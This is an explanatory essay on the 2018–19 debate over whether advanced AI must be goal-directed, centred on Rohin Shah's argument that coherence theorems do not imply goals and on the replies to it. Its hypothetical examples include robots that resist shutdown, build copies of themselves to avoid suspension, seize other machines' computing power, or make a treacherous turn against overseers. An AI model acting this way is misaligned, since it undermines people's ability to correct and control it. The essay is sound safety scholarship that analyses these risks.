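# Must advanced AI be goal-directed? Rohin Shah's 2018–19 argument and the debate that followed

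## Before December 2018: the argument that a powerful AI must maximize expected utility

In AI safety, a system counts as goal-directed if the best way to predict what it will do in a new situation is to ask what would achieve some goal. A person hunting for a job is goal-directed in this sense, while a printed table of chess openings isn't. Whether a sufficiently advanced AI must be goal-directed is one of the older questions in the field. If it must, anyone who builds a very capable AI also builds something with aims of its own, and safety becomes largely a matter of getting those aims right. If not, engineers could in principle build systems that predict, plan or advise extremely well without pursuing a goal, and several of the best-known worries about AI would not apply to them.

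Early writers on AI risk often thought that advanced AI must be goal-directed, and they cited theorems about rational choice as support. In December 2018 and January 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, argued in a series of online posts that the theorems do not show this.

Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, calls this worry the Misspecified Goal argument. A very intelligent system can plan far ahead in pursuit of its goals, so if those goals differ even slightly from what its designers wanted, the system ends up working against its designers. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off. If it plans far enough ahead, it therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it any wish to survive.

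When a reader asked who holds this argument, Shah looked briefly for a good citation and didn't find one. He said he kept hearing it in conversation, especially from people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. He also said that he accepts the argument, provided the AI has goals. The argument therefore depends on that condition, which people used the theorems to support.

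### Utility functions and the VNM theorem

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given that action. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines the term in roughly this way.

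Why think that any agent behaves this way? The classic reason is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, usually known as the VNM theorem. It concerns an agent that has preferences over gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The preferences have to obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
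- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mix of A and C (a 70% chance of A and otherwise C, say) is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for a biased coin.

If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

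The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and is indifferent between a certain banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the cherry 0, the banana has a utility of 0.7. These utilities determine the agent's other choices among these fruits. It will keep its banana rather than accept a coin flip between an apple and a cherry, which has an expected utility of 0.5. It will trade the banana for an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of a cherry, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change the agent's choices.

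The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. The agent doesn't need to store that function or calculate expected utilities. The theorem applies whether the outcomes are pieces of fruit, states of the whole world at one moment, or entire histories of the world.

### Losing money in circles

The usual defense of the axioms is that an agent who breaks one can lose things it values and get nothing back, so following them is more than a matter of taste.

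Transitivity is the easiest case. An agent that violates it might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and pay a cent for any swap it likes. Suppose it starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana. The agent pays a cent for each swap and ends the round with the apple it started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has the apple and one cent. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

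This is a money pump. It hurts the agent only if the agent has some use for the cents, so AI Impacts supposes that money buys fruit and that the agent likes any fruit better than none. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adds the stricter condition that the agent must know in advance what sequence of decisions it faces and still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Otherwise the agent's ignorance, rather than its preferences, could explain the loss.

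The argument for independence is more involved. The standard example of a violation is the Allais paradox, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a version with round numbers. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and did more than anyone to bring these arguments into AI safety.) When people are offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. When other people are offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. Anyone who would make both choices can't be maximizing the expected value of any utility function over the sums of money. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain million means that u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M). Choosing the 45% gamble means that 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts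 the first inequality.

Yudkowsky adds a coin and a switch to show how the contradiction loses the player money. The coin decides whether there will be a prize. The switch, which starts at A, decides whether that prize would be a certain million (A) or a 90% chance of five million (B). Before the flip, A gives the player a 50% chance of one million and B gives her a 45% chance of five million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands in her favor, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million. She now prefers A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. If the coin lands against her, there is no prize and she has wasted one penny. Either way, she ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone.

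These are called coherence arguments. Their conclusion is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept a course of action that is worse by its own standards. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not theorems. For an actual theorem, he refers the reader to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. He is still confident that a large family of theorems supports the examples, a claim that *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) later disputed.

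Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2017 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, so it predates Shah's posts. It appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, only in 2019.

### From coherence to danger

None of this is about AI yet. The argument that many readers took from Yudkowsky's writing goes something like this:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it values.
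2. A sufficiently powerful agent won't do that, at least not in any way humans could spot.
3. So a sufficiently powerful agent will look to us like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous unless their utility function is almost exactly right.
5. So a sufficiently powerful AI is dangerous by default.

Shah's objection, in brief, is that step 3 is true of any behavior whatsoever and so cannot support step 4.

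Yudkowsky defends the first three steps in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He describes an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose, and $50 more back to Berkeley, ending up where it started but $150 poorer. Any strong process of improvement, he argues, would tend to remove such behavior. The agent may notice the waste and change itself, or its programmers may notice first and correct it, since they don't want to pay for the taxis either. A training process that rewards good results would also penalize the loop, even if nobody involved knew any decision theory.

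Yudkowsky's claim is about what people could predict. If humans can easily foresee a damaging mistake, so can the agent, and the agent will have fixed it. He does not claim that a powerful agent would be perfectly coherent, because that takes far too much computation. Suppose an agent is asked how likely a mathematical theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that the theorem and a helpful lemma are both true. Hearing the lemma may help the agent see how the proof goes. It may then give the pair a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone, although two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either one is by itself.

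Arbital's page also lists ways the argument could fail. Some incoherence might do the agent no harm, in which case nothing would remove it. There might be a better decision theory that nobody has found. Or someone might get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms with a lot of computing power, and then keep it from modifying itself. Yudkowsky's advice is much more cautious than the five steps above. He says that no plan for safe AI should depend on the claim without further safeguards unless the claim is extremely probable.

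The best-known source for step 4 is a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in May 2016, of which MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript. He asks the audience to imagine a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function leaves out nearly everything people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also gives the robot no reason ever to stop, because the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1 and another bucket always raises it slightly. Adding a suspend button makes the problem worse, because the robot can raise the probability slightly by building other robots that will carry on if someone suspends it. Yudkowsky stresses that the robot needs no survival instinct to do this.

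### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described the same pattern almost a decade before in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He warns that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them with great care. His "drives" are tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he expects them in systems of nearly every design. He argues that a system that improves itself will try to make its goals precise by expressing them as a utility function, and will then try to protect that function from change. It will also protect itself and acquire resources.

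Omohundro's standard illustration is a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it resists being unplugged. More computing power would improve its chess, so it tries to take over other people's machines. In the text of his 2008 conference talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He develops the example further in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his own website.

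Writers on AI risk came to call aims such as acquiring resources and staying in operation convergent instrumental subgoals, because they are useful for nearly any final goal. The reasoning is persuasive for a system that has a final goal, but Omohundro includes having one in his definition of an intelligent system and does not argue for it. In the paper, he defines an artificial intelligence of any design as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, and in the talk he defines an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal." He adds in the talk that he doesn't care whether someone builds it from neural nets or theorem provers. The argument therefore applies to goal-directed systems however they are built, but its definition excludes any capable system that isn't trying to accomplish anything.

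### What did Yudkowsky mean?

Omohundro's starting point is plain to see. Yudkowsky's is harder to pin down, and people have argued about it since Shah's posts appeared.

Shah took him to be saying that we can infer that an agent maximizes expected utility just from knowing that it is very intelligent. On this reading, the mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent AI except its utility function, so any safety proposal that doesn't work on the utility function is a waste of time. The other, more modest reading is that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model how it pursues them, but the theorems don't establish whether it has any.

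In February 2019 Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, told Shah that Yudkowsky had explicitly disclaimed the stronger view. Dai cited the caveat about fixed algorithms and a companion page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015), which distinguishes being "cognitively powerful" from having gone through strong, general optimization. Only the optimized agents should look coherent. The page gives two reasons to expect powerful agents to be optimized as well: the practical routes to a powerful mind involve a lot of optimization, and a powerful mind would then optimize itself. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75%, which suggests he did not regard the claim as a theorem.

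Shah became less sure of his reading, though he would still have bet on it at even odds. He said he couldn't tell what "optimized" was supposed to mean. Known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, are often highly optimized already. He also pointed out that his posts never named Yudkowsky, but linked to Yudkowsky's essays as the best statement of a view that Shah believed to be common.

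Dai's evidence counts against the claim that intelligence is enough. It doesn't quite establish the modest reading, because a highly optimized system need not have goals. Yudkowsky's examples support that reading better. His Stanford talk opens with AIs that make good decisions "in the service of whatever goals they may have been programmed with," so he assumes from the start that they have goals. In his 2017 essay, a hospital administrator named Robert must divide a fixed budget among treatments. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, then Robert's spending must fit some consistent price per life, even if he finds such a price repugnant. But Yudkowsky says he is supposing that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, and that logic alone could never show this. Another LessWrong post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, has the same kind of condition, because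 its conclusion holds for someone with "a consistent direction" in which they are trying to steer the future.

So the modest reading probably fits the texts better, but it is easy to see how people came away with the stronger one. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky concludes that advanced agents will behave "as if" they had consistent utility functions, and in the next passage he gives a robot a utility function about a cauldron. He doesn't explain why an agent that merely avoids wasting its money should care about anything in the world around it. Shah later said it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had intended the stronger claim, because readers were coming away with it anyway.

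## December 2018 to January 2019: Shah's case that intelligence does not require goals

Shah made his case in four posts. In the first, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he discussed what it means for a system to have a goal. His main example was a pair of programs that play tic-tac-toe.

One program takes the rules and the current board and finds its move by minimax search. It examines every way the game could continue, assuming the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other program looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table contains the moves minimax would find, the two programs play identically.

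If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, given the new rules, still plays perfectly. The other program's table still holds the old moves, so it loses to any attentive player. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts the minimax program's play in the new game but not the table's, which is why Shah would call only the minimax program goal-directed. The worry about the coffee robot is also a prediction about a new situation, in which someone reaches for the switch, and it comes from asking what would get the coffee fetched.

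Shah doesn't count "make the moves in the table" as a goal of the table program, but he admits that he has no theory of what does count. He also doesn't want to define goals by a system's internal workings. A program that searches for the best action usually has a goal, but many people pursue goals without any goal built into their brains. When a commenter suggested that some goal must have gone into making the table, Shah agreed but answered that this goal need not be inside the AI.

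Shah also suspected that people attribute goals to whatever they don't understand. Once you know that OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself, you can guess that it will cope badly with tricks it never met in training. You couldn't guess that just from assuming it wants to win. If we describe a system as pursuing a goal only because we have no better model of it, that description is a weak basis for confident predictions about superintelligent machines.

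### A utility function for every policy

The central post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, appeared on December 3, 2018, at first with "imply" in place of "entail." In it, Shah distinguishes the claim that we can infer that a system has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent from the claim that humans are especially likely to build systems with goals. The post addresses only the first claim.

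The argument rests on a short construction. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to a given time, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it might face. Take any policy you like and define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes this function whatever its policy is.

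Shah gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A," and an agent whose policy was made by picking one action at random for each history. All of them maximize expected utility in the sense above, but none of them seems to pursue a goal. Their utility functions also don't help predict what they will do, because nobody can write those functions down without already knowing the policy. By contrast, "win at tic-tac-toe" fits in a few words and lets you predict what the minimax program will do in positions you have never seen.

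A commenter wondered whether the twitching robot might be dangerous, since it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might gather resources to keep itself running. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but he had in mind a random number generator wired to some motors. If that machine breaks down, we can say afterward that its utility function assigned a value of 1 to breaking at exactly that moment. The utility function is only our description of the machine, which was never trying to do anything.

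Under Shah's construction, the agent in the fruit example loses nothing by its own standards when it is money-pumped into paying three cents to get its own apple back. Each swap it makes has a utility of 1 and each refusal has a utility of 0. A history with three swaps is therefore a different outcome from a history with none, and the agent prefers it. People who ride a Ferris wheel also pay to end up where they started, and few would say the operator has exploited them.

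The pump does work if the agent cares only about world states, which are snapshots of the world at one time, without the path that led there. Then the apple with 97 cents is worse than the apple with a dollar. But the VNM theorem doesn't require preferences of that kind, and Shah saw no reason to assume them. Preferences over snapshots also leave out a lot that people care about, such as whether someone got their money honestly. When a commenter proposed restricting the discussion to world states, Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI should have preferences over them. He thought there were good reasons to expect something like such preferences, for example that people will want goal-directed machines. He already agreed, he said, that an AI would be goal-directed given such a reason, and his construction was meant only to show that a reason is needed.

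Yudkowsky's remark that programmers would correct the agent with the taxis fits this quite well. The remark is plausible, but it is a claim about programmers and their budgets and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

### When the episode can end

Shah noted that the construction wasn't new. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. They used a similar construction for a more hopeful purpose, to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants. If there are any such histories, it is enough to reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They point out that whether anyone could learn this function from a realistic amount of feedback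 is a separate question.

David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, noticed a gap in Shah's version. Suppose the policy's first action ends the episode. An agent that follows the policy then scores 1 in total. An agent that does something else first scores 0 for that step but keeps running. If it then does what the policy prescribes for its history at each of the next two steps, it scores 2. So the policy doesn't maximize U.

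The repair gives the agent 0 at every step from its first deviation on. An agent that first departs from the policy at step 5 has collected 4 points and will never get another, while an agent that stays with the policy gets at least 5. The same is true for any step, so following the policy is again the best an agent can do. Shah replied that he had assumed episodes never end, in which case either version works.

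Krueger thought Shah's conclusion was correct and highly valuable, but that limits on computation could bring back much of the argument Shah was criticizing. An agent with ten possible observations at each step could face 10^100 different sequences of observations after a hundred steps. Nobody can build a table that lists a random action for each sequence, so real agents have to be more orderly. Krueger suspected that agents that are incoherent in a more everyday sense would also be harder to build. Shah pointed out that the twitching robot needs no table. He accepted the broader point as a version of the economic efficiency argument, which bears on the claim about what people will build.

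### But are these agents intelligent?

A twitching robot seems neither dangerous nor intelligent. Shah answers that an agent could know exactly how the world will develop, and how to bring about any result you name, without acting on that knowledge. If we looked inside, we might find a part that predicts the future very well but has no influence on what the agent does. He thinks such an agent is possible in principle and seems intelligent. A reader who disagrees is probably defining intelligence to include pursuing goals. In that case, Shah says, his argument becomes that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, because other systems could be just as useful without the same risks.

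The example is fairly artificial. Nobody would pay for a brilliant predictor that isn't connected to anything, and Shah "wholeheartedly" agrees that no one would build one. But this, too, is an empirical fact about the people who build AI, and the example only needs to show that inferring goals from intelligence depends on such facts.

The claim that a utility function must be almost exactly right is harder to assess. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, the error leads only to a stubbed toe. Shah argues that mistakes become catastrophic when the function is wrong about some high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions built from such concepts are a small, special group, and they are the ones that produce goal-directed behavior. He adds that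 he would usually expect an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it to be goal-directed. Someone had to write the function down, so it must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals.

In later comments on the post, Shah restated the point by describing the VNM theorem as a method of compression. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. A full list of what an agent would choose from each pair has 4,950 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes contains the same information. There are also infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, so no list could cover them all. The theorem shows that if the agent's choices obey the axioms, 100 numbers are still enough, one for each outcome. The danger from AI depends on how a system ranks particular outcomes, such as those in which humans lose control, and the theorem doesn't limit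 what the numbers for those outcomes are.

Shah also asked readers to imagine a deterministic universe and an AI that predicts it perfectly. It has no use for gambles, so transitivity is nearly all that remains of the theorem. If AI would be just as dangerous in that universe, anyone who derives the danger from the theorem has to derive it from transitivity. Shah thought that something must have gone wrong in such an argument. (He later found that philosophers had discussed the move from snapshots to histories long before, under the name "fine individuation," and had worried that it makes the axioms trivial.)

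### Why people might build goal-directed AI anyway

On January 5, 2019, Shah returned to a claim he had set aside, that people will build goal-directed AI by default. He thought this quite likely. If goals were a mathematical consequence of intelligence, people could only try to get them right. But if AI has goals because engineers find it convenient to build it that way, people can also look for other designs or try to persuade the engineers not to.

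The plainest reason to expect people to build goal-directed AI is economic. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them. Shah says this strictly shows only that the human and the AI together should pursue a goal. If the AI is much smarter than the human, it should probably make nearly all the decisions, and then it will look goal-directed by itself. But a person could still decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only until evening. Shah doesn't think this is safe, since a day of very powerful planning could do plenty of harm, but the system would be useful without having a long-term goal. A commenter on his opening post had made a related argument about competition. Once some people have artificial agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, the obvious way for others to keep up is to build their own. Shah agreed with that argument too,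 but thought it left possible solutions besides working out how to align a goal-directed AI.

Pursuing a goal is also one of the few known ways for an AI to do better than people. The standard example is move 37 in a game played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. No human would have recommended the move, and it changed the course of the game. Shah considers this a good argument. He tentatively suggests two other ways to get the same benefit. A system might learn how humans reason and then reason like that for much longer than a human could, or it might stay unsure of its goal and ask when the possibilities are very different.

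Shah said that if he had to guess which method would produce AI beyond human ability, he would guess reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In theory, this should produce an agent that pursues long-term goals. But in early 2019, he didn't think existing systems behaved like one. They mostly repeated what had worked before and did badly in situations unlike their training. He would not expect such a system to make a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its overseers, because that is by definition something it has never done before.

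Training also took place in episodes, so Shah expected the agent to care at most about the current one. For some jobs, an episode would be very long. Training an AI chief executive this way would require letting it run companies from start to finish, many times. A system might instead learn a model of the world from fragments of such careers and generalize from it, but Shah didn't expect that to work, even with further research. He concluded that an AI executive would probably need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed agent. He later revised this part of his case more than any other.

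One commenter doubted the point about episodes. The commenter argued that training selects a system for its results, and that a system that came to value something because it brought reward might go on valuing it after the episode ends. The reply was that training would tend to weed out such a system, since it might spend the episode making money for later and earn no reward in the meantime.

Shah found two further reasons less convincing. One is that humans, and perhaps other animals, are the only generally intelligent agents we know, and they seem to be goal-directed. But this is close to a sample of one, or a few if octopuses count as a separate case, and evolution produced all of them by blind search. The observation made Shah warier of using evolutionary search to create AI, but he thought it was weak evidence about other methods.

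The remaining reason to build goal-directed AI is that goals make a system predictable. If you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, you can't predict his moves, but you can predict that he will win. Shah found this a strange reason, because if goal-directed AI tends to end in catastrophe, being able to predict the catastrophe isn't much of an advantage. The builders would also usually know more about a system than just its goal, and could use that knowledge to predict its behavior better.

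### Is an imitator goal-directed?

In the same post, Shah mentions imitation learning, in which a system learns to do what a person would do, as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. Wei Dai doubted this. He argued that if the person has goals, then to predict what she would do in a situation it has never seen, the system has to work out what would serve those goals, which is the same kind of computation a goal-directed agent does. He considered a system that can't do this more of a tool than an agent.

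Shah answered that humans are only partly goal-directed, so a faithful copy would be too. He also thought borrowed goals are different, because if he gives up one goal for another and his assistant follows him, the assistant was never really directed at the old goal. Another reader asked whether he meant a finished network or a system that keeps learning. A finished network trained while Shah was pursuing the old goal would probably keep pursuing it. Shah meant a system that keeps learning.

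In his best example, the imitator comes across a valuable resource of a kind it has never seen. An agent with its own goal would take it, because resources help with almost anything. The imitator would take it only if it were confident that the human would, and would otherwise watch or ask. Shah conceded that this assumes imitation learning that tracks its own uncertainty. A system trained with the methods of the time might take the resource, ignore it or burn it.

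Dai seems to be right that the imitator is goal-directed, if that means the best way to predict a system is to ask what would achieve some goal, since a good imitator of a job hunter will apply for jobs. But Shah's distinction matters for safety, because most of the danger came from subgoals such as acquiring resources, and the imitator need not have any beyond those of the person it copies. Another commenter noted that greater ability makes a human better at getting what she wants, while it should only make the imitator better at imitating the human as she was before.

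### Designs without a single long-term goal

A few days later, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah sketched what safety researchers might work on instead. He had entered the field thinking the problem was to find the right utility function, and had worked on inferring people's values from their behavior. He now thought he had absorbed an assumption that writers on AI risk seldom stated.

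His simplest alternative is an AI that follows instructions with common sense. If you ask it for coffee, it sets out to get some, but it lets you switch it off along the way because it understands that you wouldn't want it to resist. Shah thought it might do this by learning human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values. Another option is a corrigible AI, one that helps its overseers keep control of it, including by accepting correction and shutdown. Shah refers readers to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for the details.

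He also mentions Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many limited systems solve hard problems together. One service might spend an hour drawing up a long-term plan. Another would spend an hour on the next step of that plan and leave instructions for the service that follows. Each might be goal-directed for its hour, but none would be optimizing over the long term.

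Each of these designs can be redescribed as pursuing a single goal. The instruction-follower, for example, could be maximizing how well it obeys orders without doing anything people would reliably call crazy. Shah didn't want that version, because it would bring back the old worry that the goal might be slightly wrong. He hoped for systems with the safe behavior built into the way they reason, so that this worry doesn't arise. He didn't claim to know how to build them, but he argued that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

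Dai asked whether Shah was more optimistic about these designs than about goal-directed ones. Dai was about equally pessimistic about both, and gave three reasons not to dismiss goal-directed AI.

- There is already a body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let people reason rigorously about their safety. A theory of corrigibility would have to start from nothing, and Dai wasn't sure that there was one to find. Shah expected that an adequate informal solution would very likely do, and doubted that there was time for a formal one. Dai answered that theory also clears up informal thinking, and that he found corrigible agents confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest drawback of his approach.
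- Goal-directed agents are efficient without further work, while the alternatives have to be both efficient and safe, and competition might push them back toward goal-directedness. Shah replied that a real chance of catastrophe is also a cost, and he hoped to convince the people involved of it. But he allowed that they might underestimate the danger or be caught in a race, and he counted the objection as significant.
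- The alternatives keep humans in charge, and humans are unreliable. Their values drift, others can manipulate them, and they cooperate badly.

Shah and Dai argued longest about human unreliability. Shah didn't see how a goal-directed AI would avoid this problem, since its goal also has to come from humans. Dai said the goal could come from idealized humans, roughly the people we would be without those failings. Shah asked why real humans couldn't defer to their idealized selves, if that seemed better. Dai answered that someone might corrupt real humans before they had that option. He saw no way to recover from that except with an AI whose final goal is to defer to the idealized humans as soon as it can work out what they would want. Shah accepted that such an AI could solve the problem, and said it wasn't clear whether an AI without goals could do anything similar.

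## February 2019 to January 2020: the replies and Shah's review

Most of the replies accepted Shah's construction, which shows that every policy maximizes some utility function, and tried to restore the argument for danger by adding a premise about the agent. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, a short page of notes on the debate, abbreviates this as "EU maximizer + X," where EU stands for expected utility. X might be that the agent can turn extra resources into extra utility, that it has a typical reward function, or just that nobody specifically optimized it away from having goals. For this to work, X has to exclude things like the twitching robot, and there has to be some reason to expect X of a system merely because it is intelligent.

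### Preferences over snapshots

The most obvious candidate for X is that the agent cares only about world states. Shah had asked why anyone should assume that. In February 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to work out what the assumption would mean. He concluded that Shah was broadly right but had made the issue look simpler than it was.

The VNM theorem describes an agent's preferences at a single moment, between gambles with known odds, most of which nobody will ever offer it. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people would see a powerful agent do over time, while it is unsure about the world. To connect the two, we need a definition of coherence for behavior over time. Ngo considers preferences over states and preferences over trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete possible history of the universe. If the agent's preferences are over trajectories, the passenger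 who pays $150 to go around the Bay in taxis may just like trajectories with round trips in them. Any behavior we observe is optimal under some preference over trajectories, which Ngo considers a decisive objection to using them.

Defining preferences over states makes the passenger incoherent, but it also excludes some sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't show whether you succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

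Even the restriction to states doesn't rule out much by itself. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything and still be coherent. An observer who can't read the agent's beliefs can always make sense of its behavior by attributing some bizarre belief to it. Strictly speaking, nobody ever returns to the same state either. The passenger comes home slightly older and with a memory of the trip. To call him incoherent, we have to decide that those differences don't matter, and no theorem establishes that. Ngo advised giving up on formal coherence as a way to predict real behavior and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

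Wei Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to care about the difference between them. Nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, so all such patterns belong to the same outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can single out the one the robot follows. This blocks Shah's construction and gives Yudkowsky's claim about optimized agents a non-trivial meaning. But the robot still maximizes the function that assigns every outcome the same number, so Ngo's point about indifference would also need an answer.

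Dai wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument was meant to support. Ngo answered that coherence doesn't help very much if we are going to argue from empirical facts about which goals to expect. This seems right, because the repair depends on knowing what people care about and what evolution and training processes select for, and anyone who knows that already knows most of what the theorem was supposed to show.

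Another commenter on Ngo's essay guessed that the right set of outcomes lies somewhere between states and full histories, and that the theorem would still have worrying consequences there. He argued that the set couldn't include every history, because that would allow AIs that are visibly stupid. Ngo replied that nobody had made the argument for such an intermediate case. He added that if an agent's goal is to follow certain rules of conduct, breaking the VNM axioms may be the best way to achieve it, and isn't stupid. Shah later added that even restricting outcomes to world states would not be enough, unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features humans care about.

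### Agents with limited computing power

David Krueger added the premise that real agents have limited computing power. An agent with limited memory has to treat many histories as equivalent, which Krueger saw as a step toward caring about states.

The memory limit excludes one of Shah's three examples, the agent with a randomly chosen action for every history. It doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which treats all histories as equivalent and still has no goal. Krueger suspected that incoherent agents are harder to build, and supported this with Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Shah agreed that an AI's beliefs would probably be consistent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but thought this was quite different from showing that the AI has a goal.

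Krueger wanted to say that real, general intelligence requires goal-directed behavior, given the physical limits of the world. He suspected that his remaining disagreement with Shah was one of degree, about how far a system can depart from goal-directedness and how much performance it loses by doing so. This is a better question than whether the theorem applies, but answering it would require building such systems.

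Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asked whether systems that learn and reflect tend to become more consequentialist, meaning that they increasingly choose actions for their results. Omohundro had argued that they do, but Krueger thought that argument assumed an AI that was already rational to a certain degree. A system below that level might never become more goal-directed, however much it learned. He distinguished this question from the claim that people will build goal-directed agents on purpose, which he considered the larger source of risk. One commenter wasn't convinced that systems do become more consequentialist, but thought that any safety plan that relies on their not doing so needs quite strong arguments, or some technology to prevent it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, later argued directly against Shah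 that there is a pressure toward goals.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested that the drift might happen because, if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to purge the rest. Shah found this plausible, but said that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI. Another commenter noted that chess and Go programs play far better than any human and find plans no human would, yet nobody had seen one kill other programs on its computer to get more memory for its search.

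A third commenter described how a chess program could come to acquire computing resources. Searching more positions uses more memory, and if memory runs out, the operating system may kill other programs to free some. The search can then look further and evaluate positions better. Training that rewards accurate evaluations could therefore reinforce opening the game with a very wide search that fills the memory, because evaluations later in the game would improve. The program would have acquired resources without representing other programs or the computer. An evolved tic-tac-toe player was a partial precedent, since it made the board so large that its opponents crashed. But the commenter conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, and the scenario depends on how a particular operating system manages memory. The commenter who had brought up chess took this as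 a reason to read the source code rather than prove theorems about agents.

### Goals as the best prediction

In December 2019 Ronny Fernandez tried another way to connect coherence with goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that what matters is whether treating a system as an expected utility maximizer is the best way to predict it.

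"Best" could mean easiest for the person making the prediction. You could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest when written as a computer program. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and searches for the behavior that best satisfies the robot's supposed utility function. The second is much longer and predicts no more than the first, so by this measure the robot is not goal-directed. For a good chess player, the program that refers to winning should be the shorter one. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed constant.

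Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than us would be best modeled as utility maximizers or something close to that. Shah had questioned this claim, and Fernandez left the argument for it to another post.

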